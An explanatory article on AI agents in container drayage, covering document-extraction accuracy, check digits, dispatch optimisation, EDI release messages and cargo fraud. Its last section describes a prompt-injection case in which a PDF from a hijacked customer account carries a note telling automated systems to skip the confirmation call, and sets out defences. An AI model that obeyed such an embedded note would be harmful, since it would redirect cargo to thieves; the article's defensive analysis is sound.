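Zhang and colleagues also found that the software tends to fill in blank fields on dense forms. If a delivery order doesn't give the last free day, the correct output is an empty field. An invented date would look normal in the transport management system, and a dispatcher might schedule the pickup around it. A reviewer can catch this by checking each value against its source, but the best system had an F1 score of only 46.4% for pointing to the right words. It scored 84.9% for naming the right page, but that is little help when the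 order has only one page.

#### One wrong field in a correct document

An average over fields can also hide an unusable document. Take an order with 12 fields, of which the software returns 11 correctly. With *C* correct values, *M* returned values and *G* expected values,

F1 = 2C / (M + G) = 22 / 24 = 91.7%.

Someone may notice a wrong delivery date in time to correct it, but a wrong container number makes the order apply to a different container.

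Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench Pro*, therefore also counted documents without a single error. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 got 61 of the 100 synthetic documents entirely right, with an average F1 score of 93.1%. Codex with GPT-6 Astra had a higher average, 96.3%, but only 59 perfect documents. Errors would probably affect fewer than four in ten ordinary delivery orders, because the researchers selected documents that few or none of their trial systems could read perfectly. But the two measures can rank products differently on ordinary orders too, so a company choosing between two products for order entry needs to know how many orders require no correction, as well as the average accuracy per field.

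One of these documents contains a list of investments followed by several amendments. According to a note in it, an amendment marked as a restatement replaces everything before it. Software that overlooks the last restatement gets 308 of 3,986 fields wrong, even though it copies each value correctly from an earlier page. A revised delivery order in drayage creates the same risk, because the old warehouse address is still in the email thread and looks valid.

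Errors may also concentrate in one field. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic bank cheques and found that its performance dropped sharply on the date. Cheques are simpler than delivery orders, and later models may not have this weakness, but a drayage company has good reason to measure accuracy separately for dates, container numbers and addresses on its own paperwork.

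### What the check digit catches

Under the international standard ISO 6346, a container number consists of a three-letter owner code, a letter for the type of equipment, six digits and a check digit. Bureau International des Containers' *Container Check Digit Calculator* describes the check digit as a way to find numbers that someone has mistyped or a machine has misread. The bureau keeps the register of owner codes.

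The calculation first turns each letter into a number. A is 10, B is 12, and the values continue through the alphabet, leaving out 11, 22 and 33. Each of the first ten characters then has a weight, which starts at 1 and doubles with each position. For CSQU305438:

| Character | Value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 13 | 1 | 13 |
| S | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Q | 28 | 4 | 112 |
| U | 32 | 8 | 256 |
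| 3 | 3 | 16 | 48 |
| 0 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 64 | 320 |
| 4 | 4 | 128 | 512 |
| 3 | 3 | 256 | 768 |
| 8 | 8 | 512 | 4,096 |

The products add up to 6,185. Dividing by 11 gives 562 with a remainder of 3, so the check digit is 3 and the full number is CSQU3054383.

If the software misreads the 8 as a 3, the total falls by 5 × 512 to 3,625, which leaves a remainder of 6. The number still ends in 3, so the check fails. Misreading any one of the six digits changes the remainder, because the total changes by a number from 1 to 9 times a power of two, and 11 never divides such a product. Swapping two neighbouring digits also changes the remainder.

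The check digit misses some errors. Terminal49's *Container check digit calculator* explains that a remainder of 10 becomes a check digit of 0, so an error that moves the remainder from 10 to 0 goes unnoticed. The standard advises owners not to use serial numbers that give 10, but some containers have them. The check also can't distinguish between certain letters. G has the value 17 and Q has 28, a difference of 11, so CSGU305438 has the same check digit as CSQU305438, which is 3. If a program read the Q as a G, the number would still pass, and only a lookup in the register might show that nobody owns the code CSGU. If several characters are wrong at random, roughly one number in eleven still passes.

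The more serious limit is that the check digit can't catch a correctly read number used for the wrong job. The next container in the same series is CSQU3054399. Its total is 6,697, which leaves a remainder of 9, matching the check digit, so the number is valid. If a delivery order lists both containers and the agent uses the second number for the first job, the number still passes the check.

To find that error, the agent has to check the container number against other records, such as the bill of lading, the consignee, the container's size and the terminal's entry for it. If the bill of lading covers both containers, even these may match, and the agent has to compare the delivery address or ask the sender. It helps to have the language model find the values and a fixed program compare them, with each comparison logged.

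*From Letter-of-Credit Requirements to Executable Specifications* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this division of work on 345 real bank cases. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents the right documents. A language model turned the bank's requirements for bills of lading and invoices into separate conditions, and a fixed program fetched the evidence and checked each condition. This method produced complete examinations for 1.8 times as many cases as prompting the same model with a few examples. Asking the model directly for a verdict never produced a complete examination.

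The study also showed a weakness in raw accuracy, the usual measure. A rule that always answered "pass" scored highest, because it was right whenever the documents were in order. Likewise, if 95 in 100 delivery orders match existing records, an agent that approves every match is 95% accurate without checking anything. To evaluate the matching step, a company needs to include known mismatches and count how many the agent finds.

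### Choosing trucks for several jobs at once

Once the container is available, the company must find a truck, a driver and a chassis. The cheapest truck for one job may be badly needed for another, so an optimiser considers the jobs together. Let x(i,j) be 1 if truck i takes job j and 0 if it does not, and let c(i,j) be the cost, including fuel, the driver's time and the trip to the terminal. The aim is to

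minimise Σ c(i,j) · x(i,j), summed over all trucks i and jobs j.

Every job needs exactly one truck, and in the simplest case each truck can take at most one job. For example, two trucks might have to collect two containers at the same hour.

| | Job 1 | Job 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Truck A | $40 | $50 |
| Truck B | $45 | $90 |

Truck A can do job 1 for $40, and truck B can do it for $45. If a dispatcher gives job 1 to A because it is cheaper, B has to take job 2 for $90, and the total is $130. Sending A to job 2 for $50 and B to job 1 costs only $95, because the extra $10 for A saves $45 on B. An agent that assigns orders one at a time can easily choose the $130 option, since each decision looks right when the agent makes it.

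With two trucks there are only two possibilities to compare. Ten trucks and ten jobs allow 3,628,800, though well-known exact methods solve this simple version quickly. Real dispatch is harder, because a truck does several jobs in a day and the cost of each depends on where the last one ended. It also needs conditions for time and driving hours. If t(j) is the time a truck arrives for job j, the appointment requires

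earliest(j) ≤ t(j) ≤ latest(j).

If the same truck goes on to job k, it must first finish job j and drive to the next pickup:

t(k) ≥ t(j) + duration(j) + travel(j,k).

Finally, the total driving time for the jobs a driver takes, including trips between them, cannot exceed the hours the driver may still legally drive.

Some conditions are simple matters of fit. The chassis has to suit the container's length and weight, and the driver may need a particular qualification for the cargo. A guardrail can check these conditions each time, after the optimiser has made its choice and before the driver receives the order. *BeyondTrucks launches tool to help fleets avoid costly dispatch mistakes* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports on a product meant to help fleets avoid assigning the wrong driver or equipment to a load.

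### When the terminal cancels an appointment

In the $95 plan, truck A takes job 2 and truck B takes job 1, both with appointments at 10:00. At 8:00 the terminal cancels the appointment for job 1 and offers 15:00 instead. Truck B's driver will run out of hours before finishing a job that late. Truck A's driver can still drive for eight hours. Job 2 takes three hours of driving, and job 1 takes another four, including the trip between the two jobs.

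| Revised plan | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A takes job 2, B takes job 1 at 15:00 | $95 | Impossible, because B's driver lacks the hours |
| B takes job 2, A takes job 1 at 15:00 | $130 | Possible until A collects the box for job 2 |
| A takes job 2, then job 1 at 15:00 | $105 | Possible |
| A takes job 2, B takes job 1 tomorrow | $395 | Possible, but adds a day's demurrage |

The third plan assumes that job 1 costs truck A $55 when the truck comes from job 2's warehouse. The last plan uses the $300 daily demurrage from the earlier Maersk example and applies if today is the last free day. The optimiser would choose the third plan, which was not available when both appointments were at the same time.

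The optimiser also has to check the timing. If job 2 takes four hours from the gate to the end of unloading and the drive back takes half an hour, truck A returns at 14:30. Pier 400's rules let a truck with a 15:00 slot arrive as late as 16:30, so the plan still works if the warehouse delays the truck by up to two hours. If delays there regularly exceed two hours, the cheapest plan is risky, and a good optimiser would add the expected cost of a missed slot to the plan's total.

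The new plan has no effect until someone changes the records. The agent should first book the 15:00 slot with truck A's licence plate, because another company may take the slot. If the slot is gone, the agent has to run the optimiser again with the next one. Once it has a booking, it can withdraw job 1 from truck B, send it to truck A, and wait for both drivers to confirm. If the agent stops halfway, both drivers might believe they have job 1, or neither might.

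Moves that have already begun limit what the program can change. Once truck A has collected the box for job 2, the program must keep that assignment and replan only the rest. Many dispatchers would also want to avoid changing other drivers' orders. The optimiser can add a penalty for each changed order, say $10, so that it doesn't reassign six trucks to save $4.

### After the truck reaches the gate

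Only the terminal's gate-out record shows that a truck left with the container, since an appointment shows just that the truck was due. The agent should compare the container number in that record with the one on the order. If the driver was sent for CSQU3054399 instead of CSQU3054383, this check is a last chance to catch the mistake before the box reaches the wrong warehouse.

Cameras that read container numbers can supply the same evidence, but their accuracy depends heavily on where they are. *TRUDI and TITUS* (Gülsoylu, Kelm and colleagues, 2025) used pictures from drones and moving vehicles in working ports. The system found the container, located the number and read it correctly in 19% of cases. For pictures taken from the ground, the figure was 12%, partly because of motion blur and numbers painted vertically. Numbers that fail the ISO 6346 check go to a list for further inspection.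 Container numbers are easier to read with fixed cameras at a gate, and Gülsoylu and colleagues note that researchers have reported very high accuracy on simpler sets of images. The 19% result is a reason to be careful with cameras on yard vehicles, but it doesn't show how accurate gate cameras would be.

After the cargo owner unloads the container, the agent looks up where to return it and creates another truck job. Sometimes the truck can instead do a street turn, taking the empty container directly to an exporter, who loads it for the next voyage. Suppose the importer and the exporter are each 30 miles from the port and 10 miles from each other. If the truck returns the empty container to the port and fetches another for the exporter, it drives 120 miles between picking up the import and delivering the export, 60 of them with an empty container. With a street turn, it drives 70 miles,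 10 of them with an empty container.

Reusing an importer's empty container for an export load saves money only if the shipping line agrees, the exporter needs a container of that size and type, and the cargo is ready before detention charges cancel out the saving. An agent is well suited to finding possible matches because it can search the day's export orders each time an importer reports an empty container. It must also cancel the job to return the container, or a second driver may arrive to collect one that has already left.

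The invoice brings together the records of all the earlier steps. Arithmetic can reveal errors in it, as it can in container numbers. In *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025), software extracted 94% of invoice fields correctly, and 91% in the lines for individual items. Its output passed 93% of consistency checks, such as whether the net amount, tax and rounding add up to the gross amount. These checks don't detect a missing charge, such as one for two hours of waiting at the warehouse, because the remaining amounts still add up. To find it, the agent has to compare the invoice with the gate and delivery times.

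### What vendors offer drayage companies

Products for this work differ in how much they leave to the dispatcher. Some inform the dispatcher by showing a status or raising an alert. Others recommend a truck or a sequence of moves, which a person can reject. Others act by changing a record or sending an instruction themselves. The following comparison draws on company announcements and statements to journalists, which show how a product is meant to be used, but not how well it works.

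| Product | Informs | Recommends | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortPro's AI agents | Flag late empty returns; announce that a load is ready | Driver assignments, according to a trade podcast | Update spreadsheets; assign drivers and create invoices on request |
| Gulf Winds' Smart Dispatching | Flags jobs at risk of delay | The sequence of moves for drivers | No independent dispatch described; dispatchers decide |
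| driveMybox in Hamburg | Shows transport status to customers | No AI recommendations described | Passes job information directly to drivers |

PortPro sells a transport management system for drayage companies. The system covers order entry, dispatch, container tracking, appointments and billing, according to PortPro's *AI Meets Drayage* (2025), which announced the launch of its agents in May of that year. A week earlier, PortPro (2025) had described agents that could assign a driver, generate an invoice or answer a customer when a user asked in a chat window.

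PortPro's *AI Meets Drayage*, an account of a webinar from about the same time, describes more modest agents. They synchronise spreadsheets, watch for empty containers, produce reports and check data from customs and warehouse documents. Chat commands that change live records are listed as a feature due that June. In August, *AI Revolution in Drayage* (Fussner, 2025) introduced an interview with PortPro's chief growth officer about systems that optimise driver dispatch in real time. These accounts, all from 2025, put PortPro closest to a product that acts, but they don't show how many customers let it assign drivers in 2026 or whether a dispatcher approves each assignment.

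Gulf Winds, a drayage company with operations from Houston to Baltimore, built Smart Dispatching for its own dispatchers and launched it in June 2026. BriefGlance's *Gulf Winds' AI Gambit* (2026), which relies on the company's statements, describes a program that takes in driver locations, available loads and the state of each chassis, recommends the best sequence of moves and recalculates when conditions change. An optimiser could do this without a language model. The company expects more street turns and fewer empty miles. The article puts empty miles at up to 30% of truck movements in the industry, but gives no figure for what the system has saved.

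In Hamburg, driveMybox handles what German ports call shunting, the short trips that move containers between sites in the port area. Strong (2026), in *driveMybox digitalises Hamburg shunting operations*, reports that the platform combines transport orders, dispatching, advance notices to the terminal and status updates. It links each order with available trucks, the container's availability and the terminal's time windows, and drivers receive the job on an app. A subsidiary of EUROGATE Intermodal runs the operation. The company reports a "medium four-digit number" of trips a month in Germany, 250% growth in a year and more than 100 haulage firms on the platform. Strong's article doesn't mention AI or agents, so these figures are evidence that hauliers will share one digital system, but not evidence about automated decisions.

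A product with "AI" in its name may still run on fixed rules. Hill (2026), in *The AI your tech company is selling you isn't AI*, argues that many "AI dispatch" tools for trucking do, and that this limits how well they adapt. The criticism is fair when a vendor promises a system that learns. But for checking a container number or a chassis length, the predictability of fixed rules is an advantage.

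Some vendors outside drayage go further. Loadsmart (2026) has announced agents that carry out freight work "end to end" in the systems that large shippers already use, with human freight operators backing them up as part of the product. A customer cannot tell from on-time arrivals alone how many loads the software handled by itself, and would need to ask how often an operator stepped in.

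## Exchanging instructions with outside companies and checking who sent them

A drayage company's agent can change the company's own records freely, but the shipping line, the terminal and the customer act only on the messages they receive. The agent therefore has to check whether the other company received and accepted each message it sends. It also has to verify who sent each message it receives, because a thief can forge a convincing delivery order.

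### What counts as confirmation

Electronic data interchange (EDI) is the exchange of business messages between companies' computers in standard formats. Lines and terminals use it for routine orders and reports, often without an immediate reply, whereas an API responds directly to each request. A port community system shows several companies the same status, while a web portal shows one company's records to anyone with a login. Email and telephone messages have no required format or content.

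| Channel | Good confirmation | How a message gets lost | How it gets duplicated | How it gets misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDI | Reply that the receiver accepted the order | Receiver's system rejects it and nobody reads the error report | Sender transmits the order again under a new number | The two companies use a code differently |
| API | Response with the new record's number | Connection drops | Program tries again after a timeout | "Request received" passes for "booking made" |
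| Port community system | New status, visible to the party that must act | A company earlier in the chain forgets to pass it on | A company's software repeats an update | Platform's status differs from the terminal's |
| Web portal | Booking number that also appears in the list of bookings | Session expires before the last page | Agent submits the form twice | Page layout changes and the agent reads the wrong column |
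| Email | Reply from a known contact that answers the request | Spam filter or unmonitored inbox | Several people forward the same order | An old instruction in the thread passes for the current one |
| Telephone | Other person reads back the details, and both sides log them | Nobody writes the call down | Caller tries again and reaches another clerk | Someone mishears a digit |

Receiving, accepting and carrying out an instruction are separate events. An EDI acknowledgement may show only that the terminal's computer could read the file, and the terminal can still refuse the order because the container number matches nothing in its yard. A gate report, such as the EDI message CODECO, later provides proof of the pickup. SARS's *Message Implementation Guideline CODECO* (2017) sets out this message for South African customs. An agent that stores all three events as "confirmed" will eventually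 send a truck for a container that the terminal never agreed to release.

Agents have made the informal channels easier to use. Johnson (2025) reports that an agent at C.H. Robinson, the largest freight broker in the United States, captured 318,000 tracking updates from a single type of phone call in one month, and a second agent entered them in the company's platform. The figure comes from the company and does not show how many updates were correct. Johnson also describes software that alerts exporters to changes in ship schedules and container return dates, which people used to find by checking carrier and terminal websites.

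DCSA's *Standards in the age of AI* argues for structured messages even though language models can now read almost anything. People used to fill the gaps between emails, spreadsheets and PDFs, and DCSA argues that these gaps become an operational risk when agents take over. As a standards body, DCSA has an interest in that conclusion, but the extraction errors in shipping documents support it. Structured messages only prevent reading errors, so a correctly formatted message can still release the wrong container.

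### A container release order, field by field

COREOR is the EDI message that orders the release of a container and permits a specified party to pick it up or have it picked up. The shipping line's agent at the port (a company, not software) sends it to the terminal. Luka Koper's *Guidelines UN/EDIFACT Message COREOR Import Container Release Order* (2022), written for customers of the Slovenian port of Koper, contains the following sample from 2004. Each line is a segment, and plus signs and colons separate the values within it.

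| Segment | Meaning |
|---|---|
| UNB+…+040606:1733+PNO26 | Sender, receiver, time of transmission (6 June 2004, 17:33) and its number |
| UNH+PNO26+COREOR:D:95B:UN:ITG12 | Message number, type and version of the standard |
| BGM+12+PNO26+9 | Release order for a gate-out move; 9 marks an original, 5 an update and 1 a deletion |
| RFF+XXX:1 | Reference for the whole order, here a placeholder |
| TDT+20+DRE3792+1+…DRESDEN EXPRESS | Sea voyage and ship |
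| RFF+VON:DRE3792 | Voyage number again |
| NAD+CF+Carrier | Container operator, here without a real name |
| EQD+CN+OCLU0951873+2210:102:5++3+5 | Container number, size and type; 3 means import and 5 means full |
| RFF+ACD:1150813X1 | Additional reference for this container |
| MEA+AAE+G+KGM:4892 | Gross weight, 4,892 kg |
| TDT+30++3 | Onward transport by road; 2 would mean rail and 9 unknown |
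| DTM+7:200406100001:203 | Release takes effect on 10 June at 00:01 |
| DTM+400:200406291600:203 | Release expires on 29 June at 16:00 |
| LOC+88+BEANR… | Location, a terminal in Antwerp |
| CNT+16:1 | Number of containers in the message, one |
| UNT+15+PNO26 | Number of segments, 15, and the message number again |
| UNZ+1+PNO26 | Number of messages in the transmission, and its number again |

The totals at the end let the receiver detect a message that arrived incomplete, but they don't test the content. The container number field accepts any text of up to 17 characters, so the receiving program has to run the ISO 6346 check-digit test itself. OCLU0951873 passes that test, but ACLU7888889, which appears in another sample in the guide, fails because its last digit should be 6.

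The two dates explain a common misunderstanding. The line sent this order on 6 June, so a clerk there could truthfully tell the trucker that the box was released. The terminal would still keep it on hold until 10 June, and again after 29 June.

A message that deletes an order must cite the original's message number. In one of the guide's samples, this number is PNO34001 but the document number in the next segment is PNO34000, so an agent that cited the document number would cancel nothing. In the same sample, the deletion has a transmission date of 3 November and the original order has one of 8 November. This is probably a typing mistake, but a program that processed the two messages in date order would process the deletion first, find nothing to delete, and then release the container. Linking messages by number is safer than linking them by date. Under the general COREOR definition in Stedi's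 *COREOR Container release order*, the message number and type together identify a message.

The sender of the sample order could have requested an acknowledgement but did not. The optional field for the inland carrier is empty, so the order doesn't show which trucking company may collect the container. A container's number is displayed on its door, and Luka Koper warns that the terminal will release a full container on that number alone if the order lacks a release reference or bill of lading.

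### When the line, the terminal and the trucker disagree

Suppose a container has a pickup slot at Pier 400 from 14:00 to 15:00. At 11:00 the drayage company's agent finds that the shipping line's website shows the container as released, the terminal shows a hold, and the booking site shows an appointment.

The three records can all be correct. The shipping line has given its own permission, but that doesn't clear a customs hold or an unpaid terminal charge. The appointment only reserves time at the gate. An agent that followed the majority of the records would send the truck even though the container might still be held, so it needs to know which record to rely on for each fact.

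| Fact | Record that settles it | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The line has given permission | Line's release order, with its dates | An email from customer service |
| Customs has given permission | Customs system | Customs field on another company's website |
| The terminal will hand over the box now | Terminal operating system | Line's tracking page |
| The slot is valid | Terminal's booking record | Agent's log of having requested it |
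| Charges are due | Records of the company that levies them | An earlier invoice |
| A particular trucker may collect | Pickup right in the port community system, or the line's instructions where there is none | An email that names a trucker |
| The box has left | Terminal's gate-out record | The appointment |

When deciding whether to send a truck, the agent should rely on the terminal's record over any other, because the terminal won't hand over a box that it shows on hold. But the terminal can't lift every hold it displays, so the agent has to check the type of hold and contact whoever can remove it: the broker for customs, the payer for a charge, or the line if its release never reached the terminal. In the last case, the agent should quote the number and time of the release order so that the line can trace it. If the release hasn't taken effect yet, contacting the line again won't help,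 and the agent should move the appointment.

Time limits how long the agent can keep asking. With Pier 400's grace period, the truck may arrive between 13:30 and 15:30. If the drive takes 45 minutes, it must leave by 14:45. Sending it before the hold is gone can still make sense. Suppose today is the last free day, so a missed slot costs $300 in demurrage, and a wasted trip costs $150. If *p* is the chance that the hold lifts before the truck reaches the gate, the expected extra costs are

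keep the truck back: $300

send the truck: (1 − *p*) × ($150 + $300).

Sending is cheaper if *p* is greater than one third. A hold for a payment that the customer has just made might easily exceed that threshold, but a customs examination scheduled for tomorrow would not. An agent that cannot tell these two cases apart has no basis for choosing *p*.

The agent should stop and ask a dispatcher when the hold has no stated reason, when the records disagree about the container or the consignee, or when fixing the problem would mean paying money or changing who collects the container. It should also ask if the people it contacted have not answered by a set time, such as 13:00, which leaves the dispatcher more than an hour and a half to phone the terminal or give the truck another job. Meanwhile, the agent should keep the appointment, because another company may take the slot as soon as it is cancelled.

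### Repeating a request without booking twice

An agent that gets no reply eventually has to resend its request, and the second request must not create a second booking. A duplicate booking takes a slot that another trucker could have used, and two drivers may set off for the same container. If the request was to hire a truck, the company can end up paying for two.

Engineers call a request idempotent if carrying it out twice leaves the same result as carrying it out once. If S is the state of the booking system and r is the request, then

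apply(apply(S, r), r) = apply(S, r).

Setting a container's slot to 14:00 has this property, but adding a 14:00 appointment does not. The usual way to make the second kind safe is to attach a unique key to the request:

1. The agent decides to book, creates a key and stores it before sending anything.
2. The terminal receives the request, makes the appointment and saves its number with the key.
3. The connection fails, so the agent never sees the number.
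4. The agent sends the same request with the same key.
5. The terminal finds the key and returns the original appointment number without booking again.

Each key identifies one decision, so every retry of that decision has to reuse it. If the agent creates a new key for each attempt, the terminal will treat the retries as unrelated requests. If a dispatcher later chooses another slot, that is a new decision and needs a new key. The terminal should reject an old key that arrives with different details, because returning the old result would cause the agent to treat the change as accepted.

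When a booking site stops responding, an agent can look up existing appointments before trying again, but this protects less well against double booking than sending a unique key with each request. If the first request is still in a queue, the agent will find no appointment and send another, and the site may then process both. Where a portal doesn't accept keys, the company can allow only one open request per container in its own system, for agents and dispatchers alike. After a timeout, the request stays marked "unknown" until a lookup finds the appointment or the terminal confirms that none exists.

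The same principle applies to incoming orders. A forwarder who gets no reply may email a delivery order again, and a colleague may forward it a third time. The agent can match the copies by the forwarder's order number, but it must still compare their contents, because the third copy may contain a new delivery date. EDI has separate codes for originals and updates, whereas an email may mark an update only with the word "revised", or not at all.

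### Letting agents deal with each other

Much of this work exists because each company has its own portal or message format. *When AI Agents Drive Logistics Operations* (Roy and Das, 2026) proposes that cargo owners' agents should deal directly with carriers' agents. The cargo owner would describe a shipment once, and its agent would request quotes from every carrier's quotation agent at the same time, rank the offers and book one. Later exchanges would cover shipping instructions, progress reports and invoices. The agents might also bargain over the price.

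Roy and Das acknowledge that a carrier has an obvious reason to refuse, because its price would appear next to its rivals' on every shipment. They answer that agents could split a shipment into parts, so a carrier that loses the ocean leg might still win the inland one. They also concede that some services lose value when sold separately. This is a serious concern for a port pickup, because two companies selling the ocean and truck legs separately must agree on the release, the free time and the return of the empty box, while a line that sells both has one customer record for them.

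Roy and Das work for IBM, which sells the software and consulting such a system would need. Even so, they place the open marketplace last, after working agents on both sides and a way for those agents to find one another. A full exchange would still need layers for identity, a register of agents and safeguards for the rankings.

Two technical standards come up most often in these plans. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives an AI application a standard way to use tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets independent agents delegate work to each other. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a manager's agent that checks its own stock through MCP and asks a supplier's agent for an ingredient through A2A. If the ingredient has run out, the supplier's agent can suggest a substitute. In drayage, an agent could use MCP to look for a free chassis in its own company's records and A2A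 to ask another haulier for a truck. The haulier's agent might offer one at 15:00 instead of the requested 14:00.

Neither protocol defines what "released" means, or whether a time refers to the start of a slot or the driver's arrival. Shipping data standards such as DCSA's are meant to define these things, but DCSA's 2026 roadmap had no API standard for import cargo release. Two agents exchanging messages about a release would therefore still depend on COREOR, a local platform or a private agreement about terms.

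Products in 2026 mostly connect an agent to another company's software, so the other company does not need an agent of its own. According to the freight company GetTransport, the trucking platform Warp published an MCP server on 16 April with about 23 tools for searching, quoting, booking and tracking, and CargoAi launched one on 5 June. Parade, which sells software to freight brokers, has opened freight offers to carriers' AI assistants through MCP. project44 offers an agent that buys freight for cargo owners. These launches show that an agent can find and book some freight without a person filling in a form, but they are poor evidence of how much freight is booked that way.

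The general internet standards for agents are also unfinished. Rosenberg surveys MCP, A2A and other protocols in an Internet-Draft, a working document for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. In May, the IETF (2026) published another draft that uses example cases to work out what agent protocols must do. A company that connects its agent now will probably have to change the connection later.

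### Release codes that anyone could use

Direct connections make it more urgent to know who is on the other end, as ports learned long before they had AI agents. In Rotterdam, the shipping line or its shipping agent used to email the customer a PIN code for collecting a container. Companies along the chain shared these codes widely, and in principle anyone who had one could pick up the container, according to Maritime Professional's *Port of Rotterdam Rolls Out New Container Security System* (2024).

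Drug smugglers wanted the codes so they could collect containers with cocaine hidden inside. Criminals paid between €20,000 and €300,000 for a code, according to an internal report by the European police agency Europol cited in *Inside Job*, an investigation by OCCRP, a network of journalists. In some cases, up to 10,000 people in a single shipping company could see the reference numbers. One bribed clerk or one readable mailbox was enough to get a code, and an agent with access to the whole mailbox would have given smugglers another way to steal them.

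Rotterdam's replacement, the Secure Chain, ties the right to collect a container to a known company. The shipping line passes this right digitally to the cargo owner or forwarder, who passes it on until it reaches the truck, rail or barge operator. Only that operator can announce the pickup to the terminal, according to Portbase. At the gate, terminals on the Maasvlakte, the port's deep-sea area, compare a code on the driver's card with the haulier registered in Portbase's platform. International Transport Journal's *Maasvlakte completes secure chain rollout* (2025) reports that all deep-sea terminals on the Maasvlakte had introduced this check by June 2025. Portbase's *End to fraud-sensitive PIN codes for all intercontinental import containers* reports that more than 1.1 million containers have been handled this way since the launch.

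Germany's North Sea ports made a similar change. In a customer notice, German Ports (2025), the platform that manages the releases, told forwarders and hauliers that PINs and release references would disappear for truck, rail and barge. Hamburg and Bremerhaven made the pickup right mandatory in March 2026, which means drivers must also identify themselves through an approved identity service so that the terminal can match their company to the container. Wilhelmshaven remained exempt from this last step because Lower Saxony had not yet brought its port security law into force, according to German Ports' *Mandatory involvement of transport companies* (2026). By early May 2026, the platform had issued more than 700,000 digital rights that year (German Ports, *Project completion*, 2026).

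These numbers show that large ports can abandon shared codes, but they don't measure how much smuggling has fallen. The change also moves the risk to the accounts that hold the pickup rights. An agent that can pass on any right to any company would be a valuable target, so a forwarder might let it assign rights only to hauliers that a person has already approved. A thief who took control of the agent would then still need an approved haulier and one of its registered drivers.

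### Impersonated carriers and fictitious pickups

A fictitious pickup is a theft in which criminals obtain a shipment by deception, often by posing as a legitimate carrier. The warehouse loads the truck willingly and may not discover the theft until the cargo fails to arrive. The FBI's *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026) describes how these schemes often work in the United States:

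1. The criminals pose as a broker and send a carrier a link, supposedly to an agreement or a customer complaint. The link installs remote-control software.
2. They use the accounts they have taken over to advertise fake loads, which attract more carriers and give them more accounts.
3. As one of those carriers, they accept a real load and hand it to another driver, who may not know about the fraud.
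4. They change the destination and have the cargo moved to an accomplice's truck.

The FBI reports that the criminals also change the carrier's contact details with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, the US trucking safety regulator, and update its insurance information to cover loads that it did not previously accept. An agent that calls the number in the regulator's register may therefore reach the thief. It is safer to use a number that the company had on file before the transaction began, and to treat a recent change in the register as a warning.

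CargoNet, a business of the insurance data company Verisk, collects reports of cargo theft in the United States and Canada. It recorded 2,072 incidents in the first nine months of 2026, 25% fewer than a year earlier, but estimated losses rose by 39% to $718.9 million, according to Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026). That nearly matches the FBI's figure of almost $725 million for the whole of 2025. California had 182 of the 547 incidents in the third quarter, and thefts were concentrated in areas including Los Angeles County.

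Fictitious pickups accounted for 25% of third-quarter incidents in 2026, up from 18% a year earlier, according to FleetOwner's *Verisk CargoNet reports higher cargo theft losses despite fewer incidents* (2026). Their share rose because other kinds of theft declined while the number of fictitious pickups held roughly steady. Total incidents fell by 33%, which implies about 816 the year before, so the shares correspond to about 137 fictitious pickups in 2026 and 147 in 2025. Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses More Than Double to $304 Million in Q2* (2026) shows the same pattern in the second quarter, with 158 fictitious pickups compared with 165 a year earlier.

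Estimates of the share also vary by source. The security company Overhaul put deceptive pickups at only 10% of US cargo thefts in the first quarter of 2026, according to CCJ's *Deceptive pickups drive new wave of cargo crime* (2026). Its largest category was pilferage, the theft of part of a load, at 37%. None of these figures separates out containers collected from ports or thefts that exploited an AI agent, so they measure the risk in the wider freight business.

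Thieves can keep up an impersonation across many shipments. *Investigation into large-scale theft of freight shipments containing consumer goods*, from Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation, describes a group that posed as a legitimate transport company and stole the contents of about 70 shipments. Authorities carried out 65 searches and detained 16 suspects in Romania and Belgium. In New York, prosecutors have indicted members of an alleged ring over nearly $5 million of goods stolen through impersonation, according to Verisk.

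Software can spot some of these frauds more reliably than a busy clerk. The FBI's warning signs include a free email address in place of a company one, an extra hyphen in a domain name and a new rule that forwards or deletes mail. A fixed program can compare every sender's domain with the customer record, character by character. But an agent answers quickly and at any hour, so a criminal can try many versions of a request with little effort.

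Checking the sender's address doesn't help when a criminal has hacked the real account. According to Verisk, hacked email accounts were the main entry point for the most sophisticated thefts of the second quarter. They can give criminals access to shipment details, contact lists and transport management systems. Verisk considers a hacked account more dangerous than an imitated address, since the thief may know about active shipments and write from the right account. In another scheme, which has become less common, criminals bought reputable trucking companies and booked loads under their names. An identity check would not have caught them, because the companies were real. For a valuable load, the broker also needs to ask whether the company has recently changed owners.

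### Text that misdirects an agent

A language model receives both its company's instructions and the email it has to process as text. Training and formatting help it tell them apart, but not reliably, so a sentence in a document can influence the agent as if the company had written it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The sentence might be in an attachment, on a web page or in white text on a white background, which a human reader wouldn't see.

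In freight, the problem is harder because the agent's job is to follow written instructions. An order to deliver to Dock 4 is legitimate, and so is a customer's request to change the address. A filter for suspicious phrases can't tell an honest change of address from a dishonest one when the wording is identical.

Suppose a drayage company's agent receives a revised delivery order while the container is on the road. The email comes from the customer's real account, which a thief has taken over. In the PDF, the thief gives a new warehouse address and includes a note telling automated systems that the customer has already confirmed the change and no call is necessary.

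**Treating incoming text as data.** One language model reads the PDF and can only fill in fixed fields, such as container number, address and date. It has no access to email, bookings or driver messages. The note about automated systems fits none of the fields, so the model can't pass it on. This defence doesn't stop the false address, which fits the address field. The note may also have influenced the values the model chose, so a fixed program must compare them with the existing order.

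**Checking through a second channel.** The comparison shows a new destination for a loaded container, so someone at the drayage company calls the customer on the number already on file, not the one in the email. The FBI recommends this kind of independent check before releasing a load. Replying to the email would only reach the thief. A text message or a call from the agent could also work if the contact details came from an earlier, trusted record.

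**Limiting permissions.** The agent that reads the mailbox can propose a new address but cannot send it to the driver. The dispatch system rejects any change of destination after pickup unless it comes with a record of the call. The agent must not be able to create that record; otherwise, the note in the PDF could lead it to do so.

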